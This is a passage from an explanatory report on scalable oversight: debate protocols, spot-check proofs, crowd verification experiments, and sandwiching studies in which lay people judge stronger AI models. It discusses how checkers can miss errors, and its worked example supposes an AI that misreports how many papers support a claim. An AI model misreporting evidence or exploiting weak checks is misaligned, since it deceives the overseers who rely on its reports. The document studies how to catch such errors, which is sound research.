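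For 200 steps that must all be true, ρ is 200, because a 0.5% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4, because the claim fails only if a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable way of splitting the claim into subclaims it can answer. Even without stability, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using comparable computing power. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting arguments, including correct but unstable ones. Each split must be small because the estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in it.

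Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. The error came from the definition of stability, so a reader who accepted that definition and checked only the later steps might have missed it.

Li and colleagues replaced the estimates with a simpler procedure. The opponent either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in single subclaims, in which case the prover loses, or selects a subclaim at random for further debate. In a version of the drug example, an AI says that two-thirds of published papers support a claim, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the supposedly favourable papers must be misreported or wrong, so checking 16 of them at random gives a 99% chance of finding a bad one. If the AI instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper overturns the majority, so someone has to check all 50.

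Random checks would do poorly on the 200-step argument, because a sample of 16 steps has only an 8% chance of including the false one. Repeatedly halving it does not help either, because each split has a ρ of 2 and eight splits multiply this to 256. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but assuming nothing about how they reach them. If the subject allows it, an organiser can still ask for an argument based on several independent lines of evidence, which suits a lay crowd better than one long chain. Mathematical proofs are usually long chains, which is why it is so valuable to have a proof assistant check every step.

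### Proofs designed for spot checks

Complexity theorists have known since the 1990s that some proofs can be checked reliably by reading very little. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover, choosing questions so that a false claim will probably lead to a contradiction. With unlimited computing power, a single prover can convince the verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover rewrites an ordinary proof in a longer, redundant form that can be checked without a conversation. A verifier who reads just three randomly chosen bits has a fixed chance of detecting a false claim. In effect, the rewriting spreads the one false step among 200 over much of the text, so a few random checks are likely to find it.

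These results apply only to statements with a mathematically precise definition, such as "this number is prime", and not to ones like "this contract is fair". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras explain that the main theorems fail when the check depends on a black box such as human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, recover part of the benefit for tasks whose result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements is wrong. If the result can survive errors in 1% of judgements, one version of their method checks on the order of a hundred judgements, however many the task involves. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, which a crowd can do. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* also works with a single untrusted AI, and lets the verifier return the AI to an earlier point in the conversation.

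All these methods assume that correct answers can be certified in some way. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that research on scalable oversight generally makes this assumption. Much of the theory also treats human judgements as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead allows for mistakes people make when checking an AI's claim.

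Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement before the conversation starts, draws one at random in each round, and compares the AI's answer with the original records. If there are J requirements and the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability c, a faulty schedule passes a check with probability at most 1 − c/J. The organiser accepts the schedule after n passed checks, where n is large enough that

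(1 − c/J)ⁿ ≤ δ

and δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a faulty schedule. This limit holds whatever the AI says, because the AI can't influence the draw. With 100 requirements, 90% reliability and a δ of 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks.

Every extra check is also another chance to reject a correct schedule, since one failure ends the review. The same rule would fail for the 200-step argument. If checkers have a 70% chance of catching the false step when they are given it, the crowd would need 855 passed checks in a row. Checkers who wrongly flag 5% of good steps would almost never pass a correct argument. To give a correct argument a 90% chance of passing, they could wrongly flag only about one good step in 8,000.

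Spot checks work much better if every check has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the work. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two large tables of numbers. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a person can apply a short randomised test that detects a wrong result at least half the time. They assume that someone who repeats the whole multiplication gets it right 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result. Five short tests lower that maximum to 3.3% and still accept a correct result at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on how reliably people do each task, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

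The method suits claims that are definitely true or false and that people can test against fixed records or exact rules, but not contested judgements, creative work, or claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations without prescribed checks, in which one AI model chose its own questions to ask another. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one verifier accepted 15% of wrong initial answers and 67% of right ones. On a much harder exam, it accepted 32% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones. The researchers suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, and so challenged only the ones it partly understood.

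## Experiments that split a task among strangers

Splitting a check into small steps works only if someone can find a way to split it and real people can carry out the steps. Several research groups have tried this with strangers who each saw little of the whole task. Most of them had to produce something rather than verify it, but they also had to find each other's mistakes.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

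Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a relay experiment that the organisation ran with 103 volunteer programmers from September to November 2018 to explore the factored cognition hypothesis. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. One is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to read the problem, write notes in a shared document and start on the code. A new player who had not seen this work then took over for ten minutes. The relay continued until somebody computed the right answer, which the website confirms automatically.

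The players started 40 problems and solved four of them in 48 hours of work. The organisers had estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32 problems. But this comparison is biased against the relay, because the volunteers split up across so many problems that 15 of the 40 chains had five players or fewer.

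The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably in part because one line of code recorded the first digit of a number wrongly. The bug was still there when the last player finished. The players had nearly seven hours in total, but each had only ten minutes to understand the puzzle and the program and look for the fault. In another chain, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, which still counts as wrong.

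One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. That player made the most progress when someone earlier in the chain had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Some players began labelling their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent whole turns tidying up. Finding a bug was harder to hand over as a separate job, because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

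The organisers concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. But they had not run a proper comparison, and they thought players might improve with practice. They also couldn't tell whether to blame the problems, the teams or the software.

### Judging one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports Ought's next major experiment, which showed people only one step of an argument, whereas relay players could read the whole problem. The arguments were about film reviews from the critic Roger Ebert's website. An Ought employee read a review and wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims and quotations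 from the review. A second employee chose quotations that undermined the argument.

The participants judged the argument without reading the review. Some saw the main claim and the subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Both groups also saw the opposing quotations. The organisers accepted a claim only if every step passed. Arguments had about four steps on average, and each step received seven or eight judgements.

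For comparison, other participants saw only the main claim, or the main claim with quotations but no subclaims. The table gives the results under the rules that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

| What the participants judged | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
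| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| An argument with subclaims, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last row has a false acceptance rate of only 4%, but the group also rejected more than half of the true claims. The organisers chose a different rule for each row after seeing the data. People who saw only the claim were guessing, yet this procedure gave them an accuracy of 55%, so the 69% is probably somewhat inflated too.

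The best rule for full arguments rejected a claim if any judge gave any step a probability of about 23% or less, which came close to giving each judge a veto. Under a more ordinary rule, which required about three-quarters of the judges to put each step above 50%, the group accepted 9 of the 25 false claims and rejected 12 of the 24 true ones. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% on most steps, even when the claim was false.

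In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges did not notice that some evidence was missing. In one case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The employee who opposed the argument could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review and no quotation stated the flaw.

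Missing context caused similar problems. One argument quoted the words "kids" and "brats" to support a claim that a film was about high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review. Reviews could be up to 5,000 characters long, while an opposing quotation was limited to about 200. True claims were also hard to support when the evidence was indirect. One review praised the film through a long description of a woman's bad luck, in which no single sentence was much evidence of the film's quality. Ought proposed letting opponents explain their objections and using larger arguments with simpler steps, but had not yet tested either change.

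### Giving the checking to different people

Researchers of paid online work had already tried making verification a separate job. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) described Soylent, a Microsoft Word add-in that sent text to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They found that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. One worker corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of errors, and another replaced one word with ten synonyms.

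Their solution, called Find-Fix-Verify, has three stages. For shortening a text, it works as follows:

1. **Find.** Ten workers mark passages that could be shorter, and a passage goes forward if at least 20% of them mark it.
2. **Fix.** Five workers each rewrite the passage.
3. **Verify.** Five new workers flag rewrites that are badly written or change the meaning, and a majority vote removes them.

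The first two stages are separate because workers who choose which errors to fix tend to pick the easiest. Workers who wrote a rewrite cannot vote in the third stage.

The researchers checked 126 rewrites from five texts and found 37 ungrammatical. The verifiers accepted 18 of these, a false acceptance rate of 49%, and removed 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, a false alarm rate of 17%. Verification reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites from 29% to 20%, but the verifiers' decisions were wrong 26% of the time, only slightly better than the 29% error rate from accepting every rewrite. The instructions may explain some of the false alarms, because each verifier had to flag at least one rewrite for its writing and one for its meaning, even if all of them were good.

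The system did better at proofreading. In five texts containing 49 errors, the crowd found 33, Word's checker found 15, and the two together found 40. The crowd correctly fixed 29 of the 33 errors it found, even though 28 of its 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical. The verifiers chose the best suggestion instead of judging each one separately. This is easier if at least one suggestion is right, but it doesn't help a crowd that must accept or reject a single AI output.

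Some mistakes happened because workers lacked knowledge or because the task was split. Workers who did not know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was could not tell that the author meant the plural. One worker cut the main phrase of a sentence while another, working separately, cut its parenthesis, and the two cuts did not fit together.

Shortening cost an average of $1.41 per paragraph, including 38 cents for verification, and proofreading cost $3.40. Cutting a 272-word blog post by 17% took 158 workers. Each shortening took a median of about two minutes of work and 18.5 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. Aniket Kittur wrote in an introduction to the 2015 reprint of *Soylent* that new methods had since reduced the time to recruit a worker from minutes to seconds.

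### Tasks that do not stay divided

Planning the stages in advance works well for proofreading, because finding one spelling mistake rarely changes how people should look for the next. It can also help with larger projects. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* describes teams of online experts who complete a series of linked tasks while software manages the handovers. In a test with 22 experts in six teams, teams with a planned workflow needed an average of about 13 hours of work to develop a rough design, compared with almost 24 hours for teams that managed themselves.

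However, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) found in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that fixed workflows fail when a task changes midway. A checking task can easily change this way. Suppose a crowd is looking for illegal contracts in a company's records, and someone on page 300 discovers that one supplier belongs to the company's director. Every contract with that supplier must now be checked again with a different question in mind. But the people who approved those contracts may have finished hours ago, and a workflow that collects only "yes" or "no" gives that person no way to report the discovery.

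One remedy is to let the crowd revise its plan. In an experiment with short stories, workers on Mechanical Turk alternated between choosing a goal for the whole story and turning that goal into small editing tasks. They wrote better stories than a crowd that made one round of improvements after another. But choosing a goal requires some idea of what the whole story needs, and a lay crowd may have nobody who can judge what an advanced proof needs.

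An early AI project had similar trouble with a fixed division of the task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People rated each summary only against the text the model had been given, so they could supervise the work without reading the book. Each training example would have cost over 50 times as much to collect from people who had read the whole book.

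Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries of parts, because errors accumulated from one level to the next. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model reported a proposal of marriage. A person comparing the summary with that passage alone could easily have approved it. Wu and colleagues also mention mystery novels, where a detail may not seem important until many chapters later.

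### A million steps without an error

Researchers have since applied the methods of crowd work to AI models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) compares the two fields directly, since both have to break up tasks to get good results from unreliable people or models. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task much further than anyone had with people.

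Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

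The model answered each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. To estimate how reliable this is, suppose that each vote is independently right with probability p, which is greater than one half, and that all the wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance of choosing the right move is then

P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of getting all s steps right is this number raised to the power s. If 1% of answers are wrong, a single vote per step is practically certain to fail somewhere in a million steps. A lead of three votes succeeds 34% of the time and a lead of four succeeds 99% of the time. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

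The model's error rate was well below 1%, so the researchers used a lead of three votes, and the system made every move correctly. Its errors were close to independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times. Some steps were still unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

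The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much work a human crowd would need to do. Suppose lay checkers judge each step of the earlier 200-step argument correctly 70% of the time, whether the step is true or false. They would need a lead of ten votes on each step to have a 95% chance of getting all 200 verdicts right. That takes about 25 votes per step, or 5,000 judgements in total, which is 417 hours at five minutes each. If 60% of the checkers misjudge a particular step, the same rule gives the wrong verdict on it 98% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that repeated votes from one AI model have a ceiling like the one Dietrich and Spiekermann found for crowds.

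The puzzle avoided this problem because every step was easy and the researchers knew in advance how to divide the task. They also supplied the strategy, and they could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the right answer to every step. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only execution at this scale. In a preliminary experiment, they let AI agents decide how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, and called the results promising. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies the voting as redundancy because it repeats the same random process and doesn't prove that any step is correct.

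Voting helped much less on a task that required judgement about real events. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three different AI models decide the outcomes of questions on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Combining the models raised accuracy by about one percentage point, whereas it would have risen by nine if their errors had been independent.

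### What experiments of this size can show

The human experiments were too small to give reliable error rates. One false acceptance among Ought's 25 false claims is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate as high as 20%, even before accounting for the rule being chosen after the fact. A crowd would have to reject 59 out of 59 false claims to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5%. Adding subclaims raised accuracy from 65% to 69%, but reliably testing a difference that small would require more than 2,000 claims in each condition.

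Ought's arguments were also easier to divide than most AI outputs are likely to be. The same employees wrote the claims and the arguments, and they were told to choose claims that suited the format. Many participants judged several steps of the same argument, which gave some of them more context than the design intended. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, had earlier acknowledged that its experiments were small and used people who already knew the research background.

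The failures are also weak evidence against factored cognition. Ought's arguments had at most two levels, while the theory relies on much larger trees, and most relay players worked on only a few problems. Practice, better software or simpler steps might have changed the results. How the groups failed is more informative than how often. Judges of the film arguments didn't notice that evidence was missing, two sensible cuts together ruined a sentence in *Soylent*, and a summary of one passage wrongly described a dance as a marriage proposal. These tasks had little in common except that people or models worked on pieces without seeing the whole, so one badly designed experiment probably isn't the cause.

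None of the three main human experiments compared the divided group with one lay person who had the whole task and the same total time. That person might have done very well on the film reviews, because Ought collected about 32 judgements for each full argument, and a 5,000-character review takes less than five minutes to read.

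## Experiments on groups that communicate: spreading errors, correcting them, and the cost of coordination

Most participants in those experiments could not talk to each other. If one of Ought's judges noticed that an argument left out evidence, they could not tell the others. Communication would solve this, but it can also spread mistakes and takes time that people could have spent checking.

### Information cascades

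A mistake can spread through a group even if everyone reasons sensibly and nobody tries to persuade anyone. In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because other people's earlier choices seem to outweigh it. Anderson and Holt (1997) produced cascades in a laboratory with two urns. Urn A held two light balls and one dark one, and urn B held two dark balls and one light one. The experimenters secretly chose one urn at random. Each participant in turn drew a ball from it, put it back and announced which urn they thought it was. Participants heard all the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball, and they earned money for guessing correctly.

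Suppose that the urn is B, and that the first two people happen to draw light balls.

1. Anna draws a light ball. Light balls are twice as likely to come from urn A, so she guesses A.
2. Ben also draws a light ball and guesses A.
3. Carla draws a dark ball. She works out that Anna and Ben probably both saw light balls, which makes two light balls against her one dark ball. Urn A is still twice as likely as urn B, so she guesses A.
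4. Dev draws a dark ball. He realises that Carla would have guessed A whatever she drew, so her guess tells him nothing. He has the same evidence as Carla had, and he also guesses A.

Everyone after Dev faces the same choice. If the first ten people draw two light balls and eight dark ones, the balls together favour urn B by 64 to 1, yet all ten people say A.

If everyone reasons in this way and relies on their own ball when the evidence is balanced, the first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise their guesses cancel out and the next two people start afresh. People in a long queue therefore settle on the wrong urn 20% of the time, however many join. Their shared answer is about as reliable as a secret majority vote of five people, whereas a secret vote of 101 people would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

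Some participants trusted their own ball when, by this reasoning, they should have followed the others. Cascades still formed in roughly 70% of the rounds in which the draws made one possible.

A website that shows its next checker "37 people have approved this proof" creates the same conditions. The organisers can prevent a cascade by hiding earlier verdicts until each person has recorded their own. They can also ask people to report what they found along with what they concluded. If Carla and Dev had seen the ball each person drew, the early mistake would soon have disappeared.

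### Seeing other people's estimates

Having people answer simultaneously does not remove the problem if they can then see each other's answers and revise their own. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two of the questions, all 12 estimates on another two, and nothing on the last two. The researchers paid the students only for accuracy, which gave them no financial reason to conform.

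An identity called the diversity prediction theorem helps to explain the results:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between each person's estimate and the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105, so the collective error is 25, which equals an average individual error of 650 minus a diversity of 625. They then see each other's guesses and change their own to 100 and 110. Average individual error falls to 50 and diversity to 25, but collective error is still 25.

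This is roughly what happened to the students. Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the diversity of their estimates without significantly reducing the collective error, so it follows from the identity that the average student became more accurate. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* measured such an improvement directly in an online experiment with groups of six. When participants estimated proportions, the median individual error fell from 11.9 points out of 100 to 10.0 after they saw the others' answers, and then to 9.8. Seeing the crowd's answers can therefore make individuals more accurate even when the collective estimate doesn't improve.

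But the result was worse for anyone relying on the group. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's 12 estimates and counted how many of the middle ones they needed to enclose the true value. They needed about two more when the students had seen other people's answers than when they had not. Seeing those answers also made the students more confident and brought their estimates closer together, but their average was no better than before. Agreement among people who have seen each other's verdicts is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who judged separately.

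The experiment used small groups and questions whose answers students partly knew, and Lorenz and colleagues found weaker effects on easier questions. The choice of average also mattered. The students' first guesses about the number of murders had a geometric mean of 174, close to the true figure of 198, but an arithmetic mean of 838 because a few people guessed far too high. The researchers judged the groups by the geometric mean but showed them the arithmetic mean. This probably pulled low guesses up towards the truth, and may explain why collective error fell slightly when students saw the average.

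### Who influences whom

Seeing other people's estimates improves a group's average under some conditions. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, arranged people in networks of 40. Participants made an estimate, then revised it twice, each time after seeing their contacts' estimates. Everyone in a decentralised network had the same number of contacts, while one person in a centralised network had far more influence than the rest. A control group revised its estimates without seeing anyone else's.

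In decentralised networks, the average estimate became more accurate because people with better estimates tended to change them less. In centralised networks, the change depended on how accurate the person at the centre was. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, for an average of 130. If each of them moves halfway towards the average of the other two, the group's average stays at 130. But if the most accurate person moves only 10% of the way, the middle one 50% and the least accurate 90%, the new guesses are 104.5, 130 and 119.5, and their average is 118. If the two people with the lower guesses instead move halfway towards a central person who stays at 160, the average rises to 145.

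The participants exchanged only numbers, although Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without 'Opinion Leaders'* (2017) described the finding as showing that a crowd can get smarter when people talk to each other. The improvement is also not guaranteed. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, individual forecasts improved, but the groups converged on roughly the average they had started from.

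Researchers disagree about how much the shape of the network matters. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of the crowd. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* instead emphasises how people's first guesses are distributed. If most guesses are low and a few are extremely high, as in the Swiss experiment, giving extra weight to a few people can bring the group closer to the truth than a simple average would.

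When a crowd checks AI outputs, we have less reason to expect the accurate members to be the stubborn ones. On a yes-or-no question, more confident people are more accurate only when common knowledge points to the right answer. People fooled by a well-written proof may hold their view as firmly as the one person who found the flaw. The network may also be more centralised than it looks. If every member asks the same AI model for help, that model takes the place of the central person in Becker's networks, and the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that members may not notice when it is wrong.

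### Answers that people can demonstrate

Groups do much better when someone who has the right answer can show the others why it is right. The standard example is the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides are E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

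Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows an even number to have any letter on the back. The 7 must be turned over because a vowel on its back would break the rule.

Moshman and Geil (1998) gave a version of this task to 143 students, some working alone and others in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups. A majority vote of five such individuals would have been right less than 1% of the time. If a group succeeded whenever at least one member could solve the puzzle alone, the expected success rate would be only about 38% for groups of five and 43% for groups of six. Some groups must therefore have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone. With just 20 groups, the true success rate could be anywhere from about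 50% to 90%, but even 50% is far above the individual rate.

Moshman and Geil attributed the result to reasoning together, not to imitation or peer pressure. A student who has understood the puzzle can ask the others what would happen if there were a vowel behind the 7. They can then see the point for themselves, even if they would never have thought of it. But a Swiss student who happened to know the number of murders could only state a figure, which looked just like everybody else's guess. Anna, Ben and Carla also could not show one another the balls they had drawn.

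Psychologists call an answer demonstrable if its correctness can be shown to people who did not find it. Even when a proof exists, the group must agree on what counts as a correct answer and have the necessary information. Members who are wrong must know enough to follow the demonstration, and the member who is right must have the time and motivation to give it. An answer may therefore be demonstrable to specialists but not to lay checkers, and a flaw in the 223-line statement about von Neumann algebras might be an example.

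*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments with a version of the Delphi method, in which people typically answer a question, see what others answered, and revise. Participants influenced each other substantially even when they could have deduced the answer by logic, and groups easily went wrong when a question suggested one compelling but wrong answer. One likely reason is that seeing an answer is much less useful than hearing the argument for it. Participants who at first said they were unsure learned more than those who began with a confident wrong answer, which is a good reason to let checkers say they are unsure instead of forcing them to accept or reject.

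In verification, discussion should help most with errors that someone can point to. If one checker in a hundred finds a contradiction between two pages, the other 99 will outvote them, but a discussion can let those 99 confirm the contradiction in a minute. If nobody finds such an error, the group has to rely on how thoroughly people searched and how much they trust each other.

Organisers can also combine discussion with independent votes. Navajas and colleagues reported in 2018 that the average of several small groups' consensus estimates was more accurate than the average of a large crowd of independent individuals, and later studies have repeated the result. If 21 groups each have a 75% chance of solving the card puzzle and do not communicate with each other, a majority of them will be right 99.4% of the time. But if the puzzle contains a trap that catches most groups, the majority will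 be wrong, as Condorcet's mathematics predicts for individuals.

### The growth of coordination costs

Discussion becomes expensive as a group grows. Each of n people can talk to n − 1 others, and multiplying these numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

A group of five people has 10 possible pairs, a group of 50 has 1,225, and a group of 1,000 has 499,500. If every pair had one five-minute conversation, each person would talk for more than four hours in the group of 50 and about 83 hours in the group of 1,000.

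Large groups avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. For example, 50 people could form ten teams of five, each with a coordinator who also talks to the other nine coordinators. Only 145 pairs of people would then need to communicate, instead of 1,225. However, this also centralises the network, so a coordinator who misunderstands an objection, or considers it unimportant, can stop it from reaching the other 45 people. Open mathematics projects have developed their own ways of organising contributors to deal with this problem.

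Groups spend time talking, and their members may also work less hard than they would alone. *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (Mao, Mason and colleagues, 2016) measured both effects in 47 teams of one to 32 Mechanical Turk workers. Each team had an hour to read 1,567 tweets about a typhoon that struck the Philippines in 2012 and map the damage. Members had to discard irrelevant tweets, record the type and location of each event, and check and correct each other's records. They could chat but were given no instructions on how to organise themselves.

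People in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people who worked alone, even though their pay depended on their own active time as well as the team's performance. A team of 32 therefore made roughly the effort of 22 solitary workers. Members of large teams also moved towards easier work. The share of their effort spent on classifying events, which takes thought, was about half as large, and the share spent on discarding tweets, which often takes a single click, was about 50% larger. A crowd of checkers might similarly approve the easy steps of an argument and leave the hard ones to somebody else.

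The large teams also collaborated more. The average number of people who worked on each event, weighted by their effort, more than doubled. To see whether this made up for the lost effort, Mao and colleagues compared the teams with artificial ones, which they made by pooling the reports of people who had worked alone. They scored each map by its precision (the share of reported events that were real) and its recall (the share of real events that the team reported), combined as follows:

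F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Real teams of 16 or more averaged 0.535, while similar numbers of pooled workers averaged 0.348. At smaller sizes, pooled workers generally did better than real teams.

The pooled workers found more of the real events than the teams did, but their maps also included everyone's mistakes. Similarly, the one-flag rule for the 200-step argument caught nearly every false step but also flagged many correct ones. Team members could notice and resolve conflicts between reports. The comparison may overstate the teams' advantage in precision, though, because the researchers accepted every report from the pooled workers. If they had kept only events that at least two people reported, the pooled maps might have been more precise without anyone communicating.

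Larger teams did better, though with signs of diminishing returns. Many of their members complained that there were too many people to coordinate and wrongly thought that smaller teams would have been more effective. The largest teams performed about as well in one hour as experienced volunteers had in 12 hours during the real disaster, using the same tweets. However, there were only four teams of each of the three largest sizes, and even the largest teams, with 32 people, were small compared with the crowds that might check AI outputs. The researchers also built their answer key from events that the teams had found, so an event that every team missed did not lower any team's score.

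### Task complexity

According to *The Task Space*, researchers have found that how well groups perform depends heavily on the task. The paper cites a 1940 study of puzzle-solving, which concluded that groups were better at tasks requiring originality and insight, but not at predictable ones. Tasks differ in many ways at once, so such comparisons cannot show which difference matters.

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, avoided this difficulty by using one task whose complexity they could adjust. Participants had to assign students to rooms, which each student valued differently, while following rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. They compared 196 groups of three, who communicated by text chat, with 234 people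 who worked alone. For a fair comparison, they drew sets of three solitary workers and selected one from each set, either at random or because that person had scored highest, finished fastest or worked most efficiently in an earlier round.

The groups' solutions were better than a randomly selected person's but slightly worse than those of the person with the best earlier scores. Groups scored less per minute than the selected individuals on simple tasks, but more than all of them on the most complex ones. Working together added a roughly fixed amount of time at every level of complexity, because groups kept trying alternatives after finding their best solution and then spent more time agreeing to submit. The benefit grew with complexity, because groups found their best solution faster than individuals did on hard tasks.

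These results measure elapsed time. Three people who work for six minutes use 18 minutes of labour, so one capable person still uses much less labour if the organisers can identify that person in advance. About 14% of the time, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with about 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest saving the best solution automatically and letting a leader end the discussion.

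Hard AI outputs are usually complex, but the room task is complex only because it has many interacting parts. Anyone can understand a rule about who lives next to whom, and adding rules does not require more training. The experiment therefore supports using groups for work with many simple, connected checks, such as a schedule or a set of accounts, more than it supports using them to check an argument that the members cannot follow.

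*Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern on the same type of task. Its 85 participants, mostly students, assigned virtual students to rooms, either alone or in video calls of three. On easy tasks, groups achieved 100% of the maximum score and individuals 94%. On harder tasks, groups achieved 90% and individuals 94%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the 42 people who worked together formed only 14 groups, and the analysis appears to count every member separately even though each group submitted joint answers. The harder tasks, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, were also much simpler than the hardest ones in the 2021 experiment.

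How people worked together may explain some of the difference. In the video calls, one person shared a screen for the group, and Nederhand and colleagues suspect that the others sometimes let that person do the work. In the text-chat experiment, all three members could move different students at the same time.

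## Experiments with lay people judging AI outputs

The groups in those experiments did not judge AI outputs. Since 2022, other researchers have tested how well non-experts judge answers from more knowledgeable AI models. Nearly all of these experiments tested individual judges rather than groups, but some of the results are detailed enough to estimate how much voting would improve accuracy.

### Sandwiching

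In a sandwiching experiment, the AI model is more capable than the lay participants but less capable than the experts who grade the results. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts or their writings. If the experts find too many errors, the researchers try another method. They want a method that works the first time, because it would have to when no expert can grade the outputs.

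Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes its first demonstration. In it, Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so no experts had to take part. One set came from school, university and professional exams, and the other was about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to search. Participants could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes.

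| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| The model, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
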